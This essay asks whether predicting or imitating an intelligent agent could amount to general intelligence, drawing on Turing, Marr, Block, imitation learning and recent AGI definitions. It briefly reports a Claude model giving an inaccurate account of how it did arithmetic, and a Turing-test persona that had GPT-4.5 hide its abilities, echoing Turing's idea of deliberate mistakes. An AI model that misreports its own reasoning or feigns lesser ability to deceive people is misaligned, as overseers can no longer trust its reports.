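# Imitating or simulating a mind: can predicting what an intelligent agent would do amount to general intelligence?

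## What it means to imitate a mind and what it means to simulate one

A machine imitates a person if it does what the person would do in each situation, whatever process produces the behaviour. It simulates the person if it produces the behaviour by running a model of the person's inner states and how they change. The difference matters in artificial intelligence because nobody has a mathematical model of the human brain that a computer could run to produce human thought. Some argue that nobody needs such a model, because a system that learned to predict what an intelligent agent would do next, and then did it, would itself have general intelligence, roughly the ability to handle the wide range of intellectual tasks that people handle. Critics reply that the inner process matters, or that engineers will have to model the brain, or that intelligence can only come from a system's own experience.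 Large language models, which learn to predict text, are the closest systems so far to the one described in the argument.

### One sum, done three ways

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) included adding 34957 to 70764 among the questions that one might put to a machine. The answer, given after about thirty seconds, is 105621. The correct total is 105721. The mistake is a common one, a failure to carry from the tens to the hundreds, and Turing did not comment on it.

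Suppose a clerk made this slip, and three machines are each built to match the clerk. The first applies a rule fitted to a record of sums the clerk has answered, and outputs 105621. The second also prints the clerk's written working: 7 and 4 make 11, put down 1, carry 1, and so on up to the hundreds column, where the carry is left out. The third runs a model of the neurons in the clerk's brain. It starts from their state when the clerk read the question, computes each later state from the one before, and ends with the hand movements that write 105621.

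The first machine imitates, the third simulates, and the second could be doing either. The second may print the working only because clerks' working tends to look like that, and get the total some other way. In that case it only imitates more of the clerk's behaviour than the first machine does. But if it computes each line from the line before, so that the total depends on the lost carry, it simulates the clerk's pencil-and-paper arithmetic without the neurons. If the neuron model, in turn, reproduces when each cell fires but leaves out the chemistry that makes it fire, a biochemist could fairly call it an imitation of neurons, so whether a machine imitates or simulates depends on the level at which one describes what it copies.

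### Levels of description

The usual vocabulary for such levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) compared a formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that he believed carries out roughly that operation, and a silicon chip built to do the same. He held that the three are similar at the most general level of description.

Marr explained his levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called the computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. The register adds because the rules shoppers think are fair together define addition: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and a returned item should cancel out. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals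 and the rule of adding from the right and carrying. Roman numerals can represent the same prices, but they make addition much harder. The bottom level is the hardware. A child who adds from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the register with quite different machinery. Marr's more striking example was a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, which ran a standard algorithm for tic-tac-toe and never lost.

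Mistakes help identify the algorithm, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. The clerk's answer is wrong by exactly 100. A lost carry would produce that error, but there is no particular reason to expect it from a method without carrying. Marr relied on this kind of evidence. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for matching the images from the left and right eyes. Both solved the problem, but experiments on human perception counted against the first as the brain's method and favoured the second.

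The levels are less separate than the cash register example suggests. When asked whether they are really independent, Marr answered "Not really", since the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware as well as the task. The division into three levels is not essential either. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had described four, including a separate one at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms.

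### Same answers, same procedure

Philosophers of cognitive science compare procedures more precisely by distinguishing weak from strong equivalence. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller calls two procedures weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also match. Each state S in the first procedure must correspond to exactly one state f(S) in the second, and whenever the first procedure leads from S₁ to S₂, the second must lead from f(S₁) to f(S₂).

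Buller takes an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One rule that fits is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

Another is the same rule with the final n replaced by (2n − n). The two rules give the same output for every input, but a machine that follows the second doubles n and then subtracts, so it passes through states that have no counterpart in the first. Flanagan was inclined to accept both as explanations of the computer. Buller objects that they are incompatible claims about what the computer does between input and output, and he seems plainly right. The example also shows that a short record can mislead, since anyone who stopped after five trials would have concluded that the computer simply repeats whatever it receives.

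If one algorithm can do a job, indefinitely many others can too, so outputs alone can't show which one is in use. Psychologists therefore look for indirect signs of the states in between, such as response time. In a 1966 experiment that Buller recounts, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, waited two seconds, then showed a single digit and asked whether it had been on the list. People took longer when the list was longer, which suggests that they checked it item by item. But the digit's position in the list made no difference, so they apparently kept checking to the end even after finding it, although stopping there would have been more efficient. Response time is also behaviour, so a machine that copied people's delays along with their answers would be weakly equivalent to them over a richer set of outputs, and fewer procedures could produce those outputs.

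Very different procedures can solve the same sum. As Pylyshyn points out in *What is Cognitive Science?*, conventional computers do arithmetic with binary codes and special operations quite unlike anything taught at school. Language models add in stranger ways. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the total and one that determined its last digit. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers as a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with the "Clock" algorithm.

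When Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. If so, Claude's explanation imitates human working, but Claude reached the total by a different method.

### Two research programmes

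Turing proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give, so he thought it should make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and so might fail the game. He called this objection very strong but was not troubled by it, because one machine's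 failure would not weaken the case for another that played the game well.

The game is a test of imitation because only the typed answers count. The same paper also contains a clear case of simulation. For any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states, a table can list which state follows which under each input. A digital computer with enough storage can use this table to produce every output the original machine would give, but nobody has such a table for a person.

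Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted a program that worked through a problem in the same steps as a person. With J. C. Shaw, they offered a program that found proofs in logic as a theory of how people solve problems (Newell 1958). They could compare it with people only qualitatively, because the available data allowed nothing more precise, and a closer test had to wait for new experiments. A few years later, Newell and Simon asked a student to talk aloud while working on a logic problem, then compared the transcript with the step-by-step trace of a program called the General Problem Solver. A correct proof was not enough, so they compared the order in which the student and the program took up goals and tried rules. This checks for something close to strong equivalence, but it assumes that what people say while thinking follows what they are doing. Claude's account of its own addition is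 a reason to be careful with such reports from machines.

Greif (2019), in *Exploring Minds*, traces the split between the two aims to the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. Its editors, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, put programs that behave intelligently in one part and the "simulation of cognitive processes" in the other. The first aim kept the name artificial intelligence, while the second became part of cognitive science.

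Usage has never been tidy, and "simulation" in particular has a broader sense in the philosophy of science. Greif starts from Stephan Hartmann's definition, on which "a simulation imitates one process by another process", a process being any system whose state changes in time. All three of the clerk's machines are simulations by that standard, since the definition covers copies of outward behaviour as well as copies of inner dynamics. Greif then sorts the simulations in artificial intelligence into four kinds:

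- Behavioural simulations reproduce some of what people observably do, without regard to the structures behind it. Turing's game is the standard case.
- Models of general intelligence aim at how any intelligent system might do a task. Greif's examples include theorem provers, chess programs and the deep neural networks that recognise images, whose stages of processing need not correspond to anything in a brain.
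- Material models of cognitive processes serve to develop theories of human or animal cognition. Marr's account of vision belongs here, and so do neural networks meant as models of nervous systems.
- Models of cognition as computation claim a one-to-one match between the operations of the program and those of the mind, on the view that thinking simply is the manipulation of symbols by rules.

The kinds overlap, as Greif acknowledges. The taxonomy lists the early logic program of Newell, Shaw and Simon as a model of general intelligence, although in 1958 they presented it as a theory of human problem solving. A language model is also hard to classify. Its first training target is human behaviour, as in a behavioural simulation, but its developers mostly want a system that is good at tasks.

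### How a machine learns to imitate

Engineers today usually build an imitator by recording the behaviour of a demonstrator, the agent they want to copy, and fitting a policy to the record. A policy, usually written π(a | h), gives the probability of each action a after a history h of observations and actions.

Turing gave an example of a policy for one history, though he did not use the word "policy". A differential analyser was a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities, so a digital computer could not predict its answers exactly, but could still give the right sort of answer. Turing suggested that if the computer were asked for the value of pi, it might choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

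The usual measure of how well a policy predicts is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the analyser answers with Turing's frequencies, a predictor that uses the same numbers scores −ln 0.55, about 0.60, whenever the analyser prints 3.14, and −ln 0.05, about 3.00, whenever it prints 3.12. Its average over many answers is 1.25. A predictor that gives each of the five answers a probability of 0.2 scores 1.61 every time. One that puts 0.96 on 3.14, the most accurate value, and 0.01 on each of the others averages 2.09, which is worse than giving them all equal probability. Log loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the analyser's true frequencies, including those of its errors, so 1.25 is the best average any predictor can achieve here.

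The loss for a whole record is the sum of the losses at every step t, −Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ). Imitation learning adjusts the policy to reduce this total, which is the same as making the demonstrator's recorded actions more probable. Training is end to end when one such loss is used to adjust the whole system, from raw input to final action, and nobody prescribes the steps in between.

Low loss on the record is evidence of accurate prediction only in situations like the recorded ones. Pylyshyn imagines a sealed box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. It is easy to write a program that reproduces this. The box is sending English words in Morse code, where the double pulse is the letter i, the single pulse is e, and the longer pattern is c, so the regularity is the spelling rule "i before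 e except after c". If the same box sent German words, the regularity would disappear with no change to the wiring, and a policy fitted to the English record would fail at once. Imitation in the full sense, which means reproducing what a system does in *each* situation, therefore requires much more than matching the data.

In a language model, the history is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and training lowers the log loss on the token the writer used. To produce text, the computer draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats. A model with only this training is called a base model. If one writer in ten forgets the carry in Turing's sum and so writes 6 after the digits 105, a good base model will give 6 a probability of about 0.1 at that point. It will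 therefore make the same mistake about one time in ten, unless the earlier text indicates that the writer is careful or careless.

The systems that most people use have been through a second stage of training. Developers commonly begin it with more imitation learning, on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which makes actions followed by reward more likely. The model attempts a task and receives a reward based on human ratings, a second model's predictions of those ratings, or an automatic check. If the reward is 1 for 105721 and 0 for anything else, training pushes the probability of 105621 towards zero, no matter how many people write it. Later training also changes other habits. Anthropic notes that pure prediction always requires a guess at the next word, but Claude, which does not recognise the name Michael Batkin, declines to say what sport he plays. The success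 of a current chatbot is therefore uncertain evidence about what prediction alone can do, and a base model is a cleaner test.

Whether an imitation or simulation of a mind counts as generally intelligent depends on how general intelligence is defined. A capability definition is based only on what a system can do. A process definition also requires certain inner workings, so one system might qualify while another with identical outputs does not.

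## The case that predicting intelligent behaviour is enough

The argument that nobody needs a model of the brain has three premises.

(1) A system is generally intelligent if it does well enough across a wide enough range of tasks, whatever goes on inside it.

(2) A machine can learn from records of behaviour, end to end, what an intelligent agent would do in a given situation.

(3) A system that does what such an agent would probably do is as capable as that agent.

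People are intelligent agents, and they have left many records. If all three premises hold, a machine could become generally intelligent by learning from those records, without anyone working out how the brain does it. This conclusion is only about what engineers have to build, so a machine that learned to predict people might well end up simulating some of their thinking, as the clerk's second machine may have simulated the carrying.

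Premise (1) is a definition, so no experiment could refute it, though people can have good or bad reasons for choosing it. It assumes that two systems with the same abilities are equally intelligent. Premise (2) is an empirical claim and the one most likely to be false. It assumes that the records contain enough information to determine what the agent would do in unrecorded situations, and that training will find a policy that acts as the agent would in them. Premise (3) assumes that the machine will keep matching the agent once the machine's own actions affect what happens next, so it is not the truism it appears to be.

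### Defining intelligence by capability

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, are based on what a system can do. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions for Google DeepMind and proposed six principles for a good one. The first is to focus on capabilities, not processes. They argue that scientists can measure what a machine does but have no agreed way to tell whether it is conscious, and that what it does matters more for its effects on the world. They add that language models have succeeded without learning the way people do, which suggests that brain-like processes are not necessary. On their scale, a general system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT "emerging", one level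 below competent.

The practical reasons support premise (1) less than they seem to. If a process is hard to measure, that is a reason to leave it out of a benchmark, but it doesn't show that intelligence has nothing to do with process. Morris and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they acknowledge that research into the inner workings of models may one day yield process-based measures, which may be relevant to future definitions.

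Later definitions still judge a system by what it does, but they measure this differently. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, test whether a system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score it on ten equally weighted broad abilities, taken from a psychological theory based on a century of human test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also use ten faculties, and cite Marr for the distinction between what a system accomplishes and how it does so. They propose comparing a system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They suggest that a system with a marked weakness in any one faculty would probably be unable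 to do some things that most people can do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more abstract measure, an agent's expected performance across all computable tasks.

Imitating people is a demanding standard. People learn new jobs, so a machine that does what people do has to learn them too. Morris and colleagues count the ability to learn new tasks among the prerequisites for generality.

### What passing Turing's test showed

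Turing's game is the best-known capability test, and language models can now pass it. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The machines' results over 1,023 games were as follows.

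| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% |

Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with its persona were right 27 per cent of the time, well under Turing's 70 per cent and significantly worse than guessing.

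The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who is into internet culture, replies in a few words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't know much about the world. So GPT-4.5 did much better when it hid some of its abilities, much as Turing expected a machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, despite being far more capable. The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their verdicts tended to be more accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something.

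Jones and Bergen seem right to conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. Their results are good evidence that a machine can imitate a stranger in a short chat, but a system that meets premise (1) would have to do much more than chat.

### Do current models already qualify?

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They used an informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they set out three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level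 problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They held that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that few people ever reach the third.

In a comment quoted by the philosophy blog Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues argue for relying on behaviour. People do not look inside one another's heads to check for understanding, they say, so it would be unfair to demand this for machines. They also argue that intelligence does not require movement, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. To the objection that models need far more data than children do, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

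Several of the replies attack the definition. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objects that it is circular, because a "cognitive" task is usually just one that requires intelligence. He also objects that it is too broad to distinguish intelligence from mimicry, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would include pyrite. The first objection is reasonable, although a list of abilities like the one Hendrycks and colleagues use would largely answer it. The second mostly restates the disagreement. Someone who accepts premise (1) thinks that a good enough imitation *is* intelligent, and so does not want a definition that separates the two. Feser wants one because he takes the essence of intelligence to be forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

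Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out a different problem. The comment in *Nature* defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but calls it an anthropocentric bias to expect a machine to do what humans do with their bodies. The capability definitions above avoid this inconsistency by covering only non-physical tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) doubts that the question has one answer, since human-level intelligence is a mix of abilities and a model may have some and lack others.

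Other critics question whether we can infer intelligence from behaviour. Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, argues that a big enough lookup table could pass any typed test without being intelligent, and that we can properly use what we know about how an answer was produced as evidence. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but needs to look more closely after learning that people have been making convincing fakes. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to build a system to produce the outward signs of thought and then test it for those signs.

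One can accept this complaint and keep premise (1). Even if intelligence is only capability, a test samples just a few of a system's capabilities, and a high score is evidence about the rest only if the system did not earn it in a way that is specific to the test. In a study that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, language models often gave news sources the same final reliability ratings as people did. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this to show that behaviour is a poor guide to the underlying process. Yet misplaced confidence is also behaviour, and a test that scored confidence as well as ratings would have detected it. Some of their other evidence concerns what models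 could not do in early 2026, and such evidence dates quickly.

The comment in *Nature* is mainly relevant to premise (1), because it assesses finished products, which got some of their abilities from reinforcement learning. Premise (2) is about whether prediction alone could have produced the same abilities.

### Predicting the answer to a new question

The best defence of premise (2) comes from *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI. Its example is an internet transcript in which a physics student asks an old professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. The transcript doesn't contain the thinking, so to predict the answer, a system needs to predict how the professor will understand the question, what the professor knows, and how the professor will apply that knowledge.

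Suppose the student asks how long a stone would take to fall 45 metres down an airless shaft on a planet where gravity is 3.6 metres per second squared. The time is √(2 × 45 / 3.6) = √25, so the professor says "five seconds". A predictor that relied on memory might find a similar question about a shaft on Earth and repeat its answer, about three seconds. Or it might have learned only that such answers tend to be small whole numbers. If it gave each number from 1 to 20 the same probability, its log loss on "five" would be −ln 0.05, or about 3.00. A predictor that worked out the time and put 0.9 on "five" would have a loss of about 0.11. As with the clerk's lost carry, it should leave some probability for 3.5 seconds if this professor sometimes forgets the factor of 2.

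Storing more answers doesn't help much, because a thousand possible depths and a thousand values for gravity already make a million versions of the question. One short formula covers them all. A change that brings the model closer to computing the square root improves thousands of predictions at once, including predictions about questions nobody has asked yet, whereas storing an answer improves only one. End-to-end training might therefore produce a model that computes physics even though no engineer programmed it to. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) bases its definition of knowledge on the same idea. A system of fixed size knows a subject if the number of independent outputs it can give keeps growing as the subject grows, because it could only do this by capturing the subject's structure.

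*If Anyone Builds It* concludes that an AI able to predict a physicist's new answer, the first time it appears, must be able to reason about new physics at least as well as the physicist. This is hard to dispute if "able to reason" means able to get the answers. But the example shows what perfect prediction would take, and no real training run reaches that. Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor, can't be run exactly on any computer. Training also pushes harder on some predictions than on others. If only one token in 100,000 depends on working out a problem like the professor's, then learning to do it, and so cutting the loss on that token from 3.00 to 0.11, lowers the average loss by about 0.00003. A model could be an excellent predictor of text by the usual measure and still be poor at physics. Premise (2) therefore requires accurate predictions on the rare tokens that depend on such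 reasoning, as well as a low average loss.

### Is it still only prediction?

Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) that prediction describes the process that shaped a model, and that this process does not tell us what the model does when it answers a question. Many people feel that a system that has learned to predict text cannot be thinking, however good its answers are. Alexander argues that this view confuses how the model was shaped with what it does.

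Alexander's first parallel is with evolution, which shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction. Someone doing a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction, even indirectly, but nobody would say this means they are not really doing maths. His second, closer parallel is with predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. A child learns to add partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Yet an adult doing a sum is carrying the one and does not feel as if they are predicting anything. If prediction could build the child's mind, then being built by prediction is no evidence that a language model lacks a mind.

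He adds an example from Anthropic's research on how Claude decides where to break a line of text. This is literally next-token prediction, since a line break is a token. The researchers found that the model represents its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space and rotates such shapes to compare quantities, which is very different from tallying which token usually follows which.

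Predictive coding is a theory, and brains may also learn in other ways, but the main point needs only the parallel with evolution. The best objection starts from *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter in *Nature* that replied to Chen and colleagues. Vannacci argues that we have a rival explanation for intelligent behaviour in language models but not in people. Language models are known to operate by the statistical optimisation of token prediction, which he considers a sufficient explanation. He says that establishing intelligence in a machine would require behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

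As it stands, this makes the mistake Alexander describes. Optimisation explains why a model predicts well, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from 45 and 3.6 to five seconds. Vannacci's standard also has the odd consequence that people would fail it if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons.

A better objection is that training on human text selects for any mechanism that produces human-like text, including shallow ones. A model should therefore sound thoughtful whether or not it is doing much thinking, so sounding thoughtful is weaker evidence of thought in a model than in a person. Alexander's argument does not address this objection. It shows that a system shaped by prediction *could* be thinking, and he allows that some differences between the algorithms of brains and models may turn out to be important. *Six misconceptions about large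 language models* (2026) warns against taking next-token prediction as proof that a model understands nothing, and against taking broad performance as proof that it understands as people do.

### Doing what the agent would do

Premise (3) has a short proof if the prediction is perfect. Suppose that for every history h, the machine's policy π(a | h) gives each action exactly the probability that the agent would. Put the two in the same surroundings. The probability of any whole course of events, with actions a and observations o, is a product over the steps:

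P(a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) · p(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ).

The first factor is the same for the machine and the agent by assumption, and the second is the same because they have the same surroundings. Any given course of events is therefore as likely with the machine as with the agent, and so is any score that depends only on what happens. If the professor solves eight problems in ten, the machine will also solve eight in ten on average.

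Doing what the agent "would probably do" has to mean here that the machine chooses each action with the probability that the agent would choose it. A rock-paper-scissors player who mixes the three moves almost evenly but slightly favours paper is hard to beat. But a machine that always made that player's most likely move would play paper every time and lose to anyone who noticed.

The proof also requires the machine to match the agent after *every* history, including those the agent would never produce but a slightly imperfect copy might. A machine that meets this requirement would be only as capable as the agent it predicts. A model that has learned from millions of writers has to work out, or be told, which of them to predict. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test when instructed to imitate a teenager who knew little about the world, and even a perfect prediction of that teenager wouldn't help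 the physics student.

Supporters of the argument usually compare intelligence to flight. Aeroplanes do not flap their wings, yet nobody says that they only imitate flying. If a machine can fly without working like a bird, perhaps it can be intelligent without working like a brain. Feser instead compares machine intelligence to stage magic. Penn and Teller's illusions will never be real magic, however good they become, because they rely on sleight of hand. He thinks that computers likewise use methods that can only ever simulate intelligence.

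The flight comparison shows that a machine can match a natural ability by other means, but it is much weaker support for learning from behaviour. Aircraft designers relied on experiments and a growing theory of lift, not on fitting a machine to records of birds' movements, which would more likely have produced something that flapped. There is no comparable theory of intelligence. A defender can answer that training makes one unnecessary, but this only restates premise (2). General intelligence is also supposed to cover a wide range of tasks, whereas an aeroplane can fly but can't do most of the other things a bird does, such as perch or find food. And anyone can check whether something is flying without knowing how it does so. People who reject premise (1) deny that intelligence can be judged this way, so the comparison gives them no reason to change their minds.

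## The case that the inner process matters

People who reject premise (1) think that a system could do everything an intelligent person does and still lack intelligence, because it does them in the wrong way. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an earlier version of Maudlin's lookup table, which could pass any typed test. He explained how such a machine would work and used it to argue that no definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour alone can be correct.

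### A stored reply for every conversation

Block was asking whether a system has thought or reason at all, not whether it is cleverer than another. Before attacking the behavioural definition of intelligence, he fixed two problems with it. If intelligence meant passing Turing's test, it would depend on how gullible the judges were, and people had already fallen for ELIZA. If it meant a tendency to reply sensibly, someone who was paralysed or who chose to act stupid would not count as intelligent. Under his revised definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This is roughly premise (1) applied to conversation, and it is much stricter than doing well on a test because it covers remarks that nobody happens to make.

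The counterexample relies on the fact that a person can type only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour. Suppose that a vast team of programmers goes through all of them and records every one that reads as a conversation in which one side's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

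1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it is intelligent by the repaired definition, but Block thinks it obviously has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and wrote it down for exactly that conversation. A two-way radio also emits sensible replies without being intelligent, but it needs a person at the other end to hear each question and answer it. Block's machine has the capacity to reply by itself, because its programmers finished their work before the conversation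 began. The example also extends beyond typed conversation to robots. If a robot's senses can register only finitely many patterns in a given time, programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of them.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, a view he called psychologism. The conclusion is modest because his example excludes only one kind of process. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who behaved as we do but whose minds worked differently. He admitted that he could not say what "richness" of processing intelligence requires, but he didn't think he had to. Anyone could see that a definition of life was wrong if it implied that paper clips were alive, even without having a better definition.

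Block used a chess example to answer the objection that he was just giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. A man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by relaying each one's moves to the other. Anyone who learns this will stop treating the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the word already allows for misleading performances.

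Block's argument does not show that a language model is another Jones just because it learned from things that people wrote. He denied that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers, and said that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. A predictor that works out √25 to answer "five seconds" to a question nobody had asked before is not passing on a stored answer. Block's machine is a counterexample to a definition, and it is not evidence about how any actual imitator works.

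Not everyone accepts Block's machine as a counterexample. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, not the nature of its processes. The most obvious oddity is that it cannot reply once the hour is over. Block answered that people would eventually stop too, since few could sustain a conversation for ninety years and nobody could do so for five hundred.

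### How big the table would have to be

The more common reply is that the machine could not exist. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, makes this point with a task far simpler than conversation. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person must return the total of each list, with the help of a book of instructions.

Levesque's Book A is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on, twenty levels deep. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and after twenty steps finds the total printed on the page. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person is not adding. But the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if the universe contained 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, as Levesque generously assumes, each atom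 would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A partial book wouldn't help, since one with 10²⁰ entries would have only a 10⁻¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the answer to a randomly chosen list.

Book B is more like a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of two-digit numbers and four short procedures:

1. To combine two digits, look up the entry where their row and column meet.
2. To combine a digit with a three-digit number, use the first procedure three times, from right to left.
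3. To deal with a column of twenty digits, start from the carried number and use the second procedure on each digit in turn.
4. Start with the rightmost column and a carry of 000. Write down the last digit of each column's result, carry the other two to the next column, and continue to the left.

If a column comes to 113, for example, the person writes 3 and carries 11. The whole job takes 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries, instead of twenty page-turns in a book bigger than the universe.

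Levesque holds that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they do not realise that the symbols are numbers. Since looking up the total is not feasible, he sees no alternative but to split the numbers up, combine the pieces and put the results together, and in his view any general way of doing this counts as addition. He then asks why anyone should expect a conversation in Chinese to be easier to fake than a sum.

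A table for conversation would be bigger. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the interrogator to 500 characters a turn, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words. This still allows more than 10³⁶⁷ different messages, and a table covering an hour of conversation, with about fifty exchanges, would need at least 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. By comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle.

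Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, asks how long a test a memorizing machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. As a rough estimate, the observable universe could store about 2⁶¹⁶ bits if every cubic Planck length held one bit. The machine's table needs a separate entry for everything the interrogator may have typed so far, so each further bit of information in the questions doubles its size. English carries something like one bit per letter, so a table as big as the universe would run out after about 600 letters, or roughly a hundred words of questions.

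### What the size reply leaves standing

Given these numbers, nobody will ever build Block's machine, and a system that copes with a long and varied conversation is doing something other than looking up whole conversations. We can infer less about what it is doing instead. Levesque's argument works for addition because we know what the alternatives to a table are, but nobody has a comparable list for conversation. The range of problems also matters. By Levesque's estimate, a table of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers was just about possible to store, and a person who used it to add two numbers in one step would not know how to add. If the same person used it repeatedly to total lists of twenty such numbers, carrying as they went, Levesque would call this addition with very large digits. A language model could likewise look up answers where there are few possible questions and work them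 out where there are many.

Block also suggested that a smaller set of stored conversations, with some of ELIZA's tricks, might do as well as an ordinary person, since people get bored and misread things. McDermott rightly objects that this greatly underestimates the difficulty. Reducing 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries to something a computer can store would require solving the problems of language and reasoning that AI researchers have been working on, and a program that used such a solution would no longer be an obvious example of a stupid machine.

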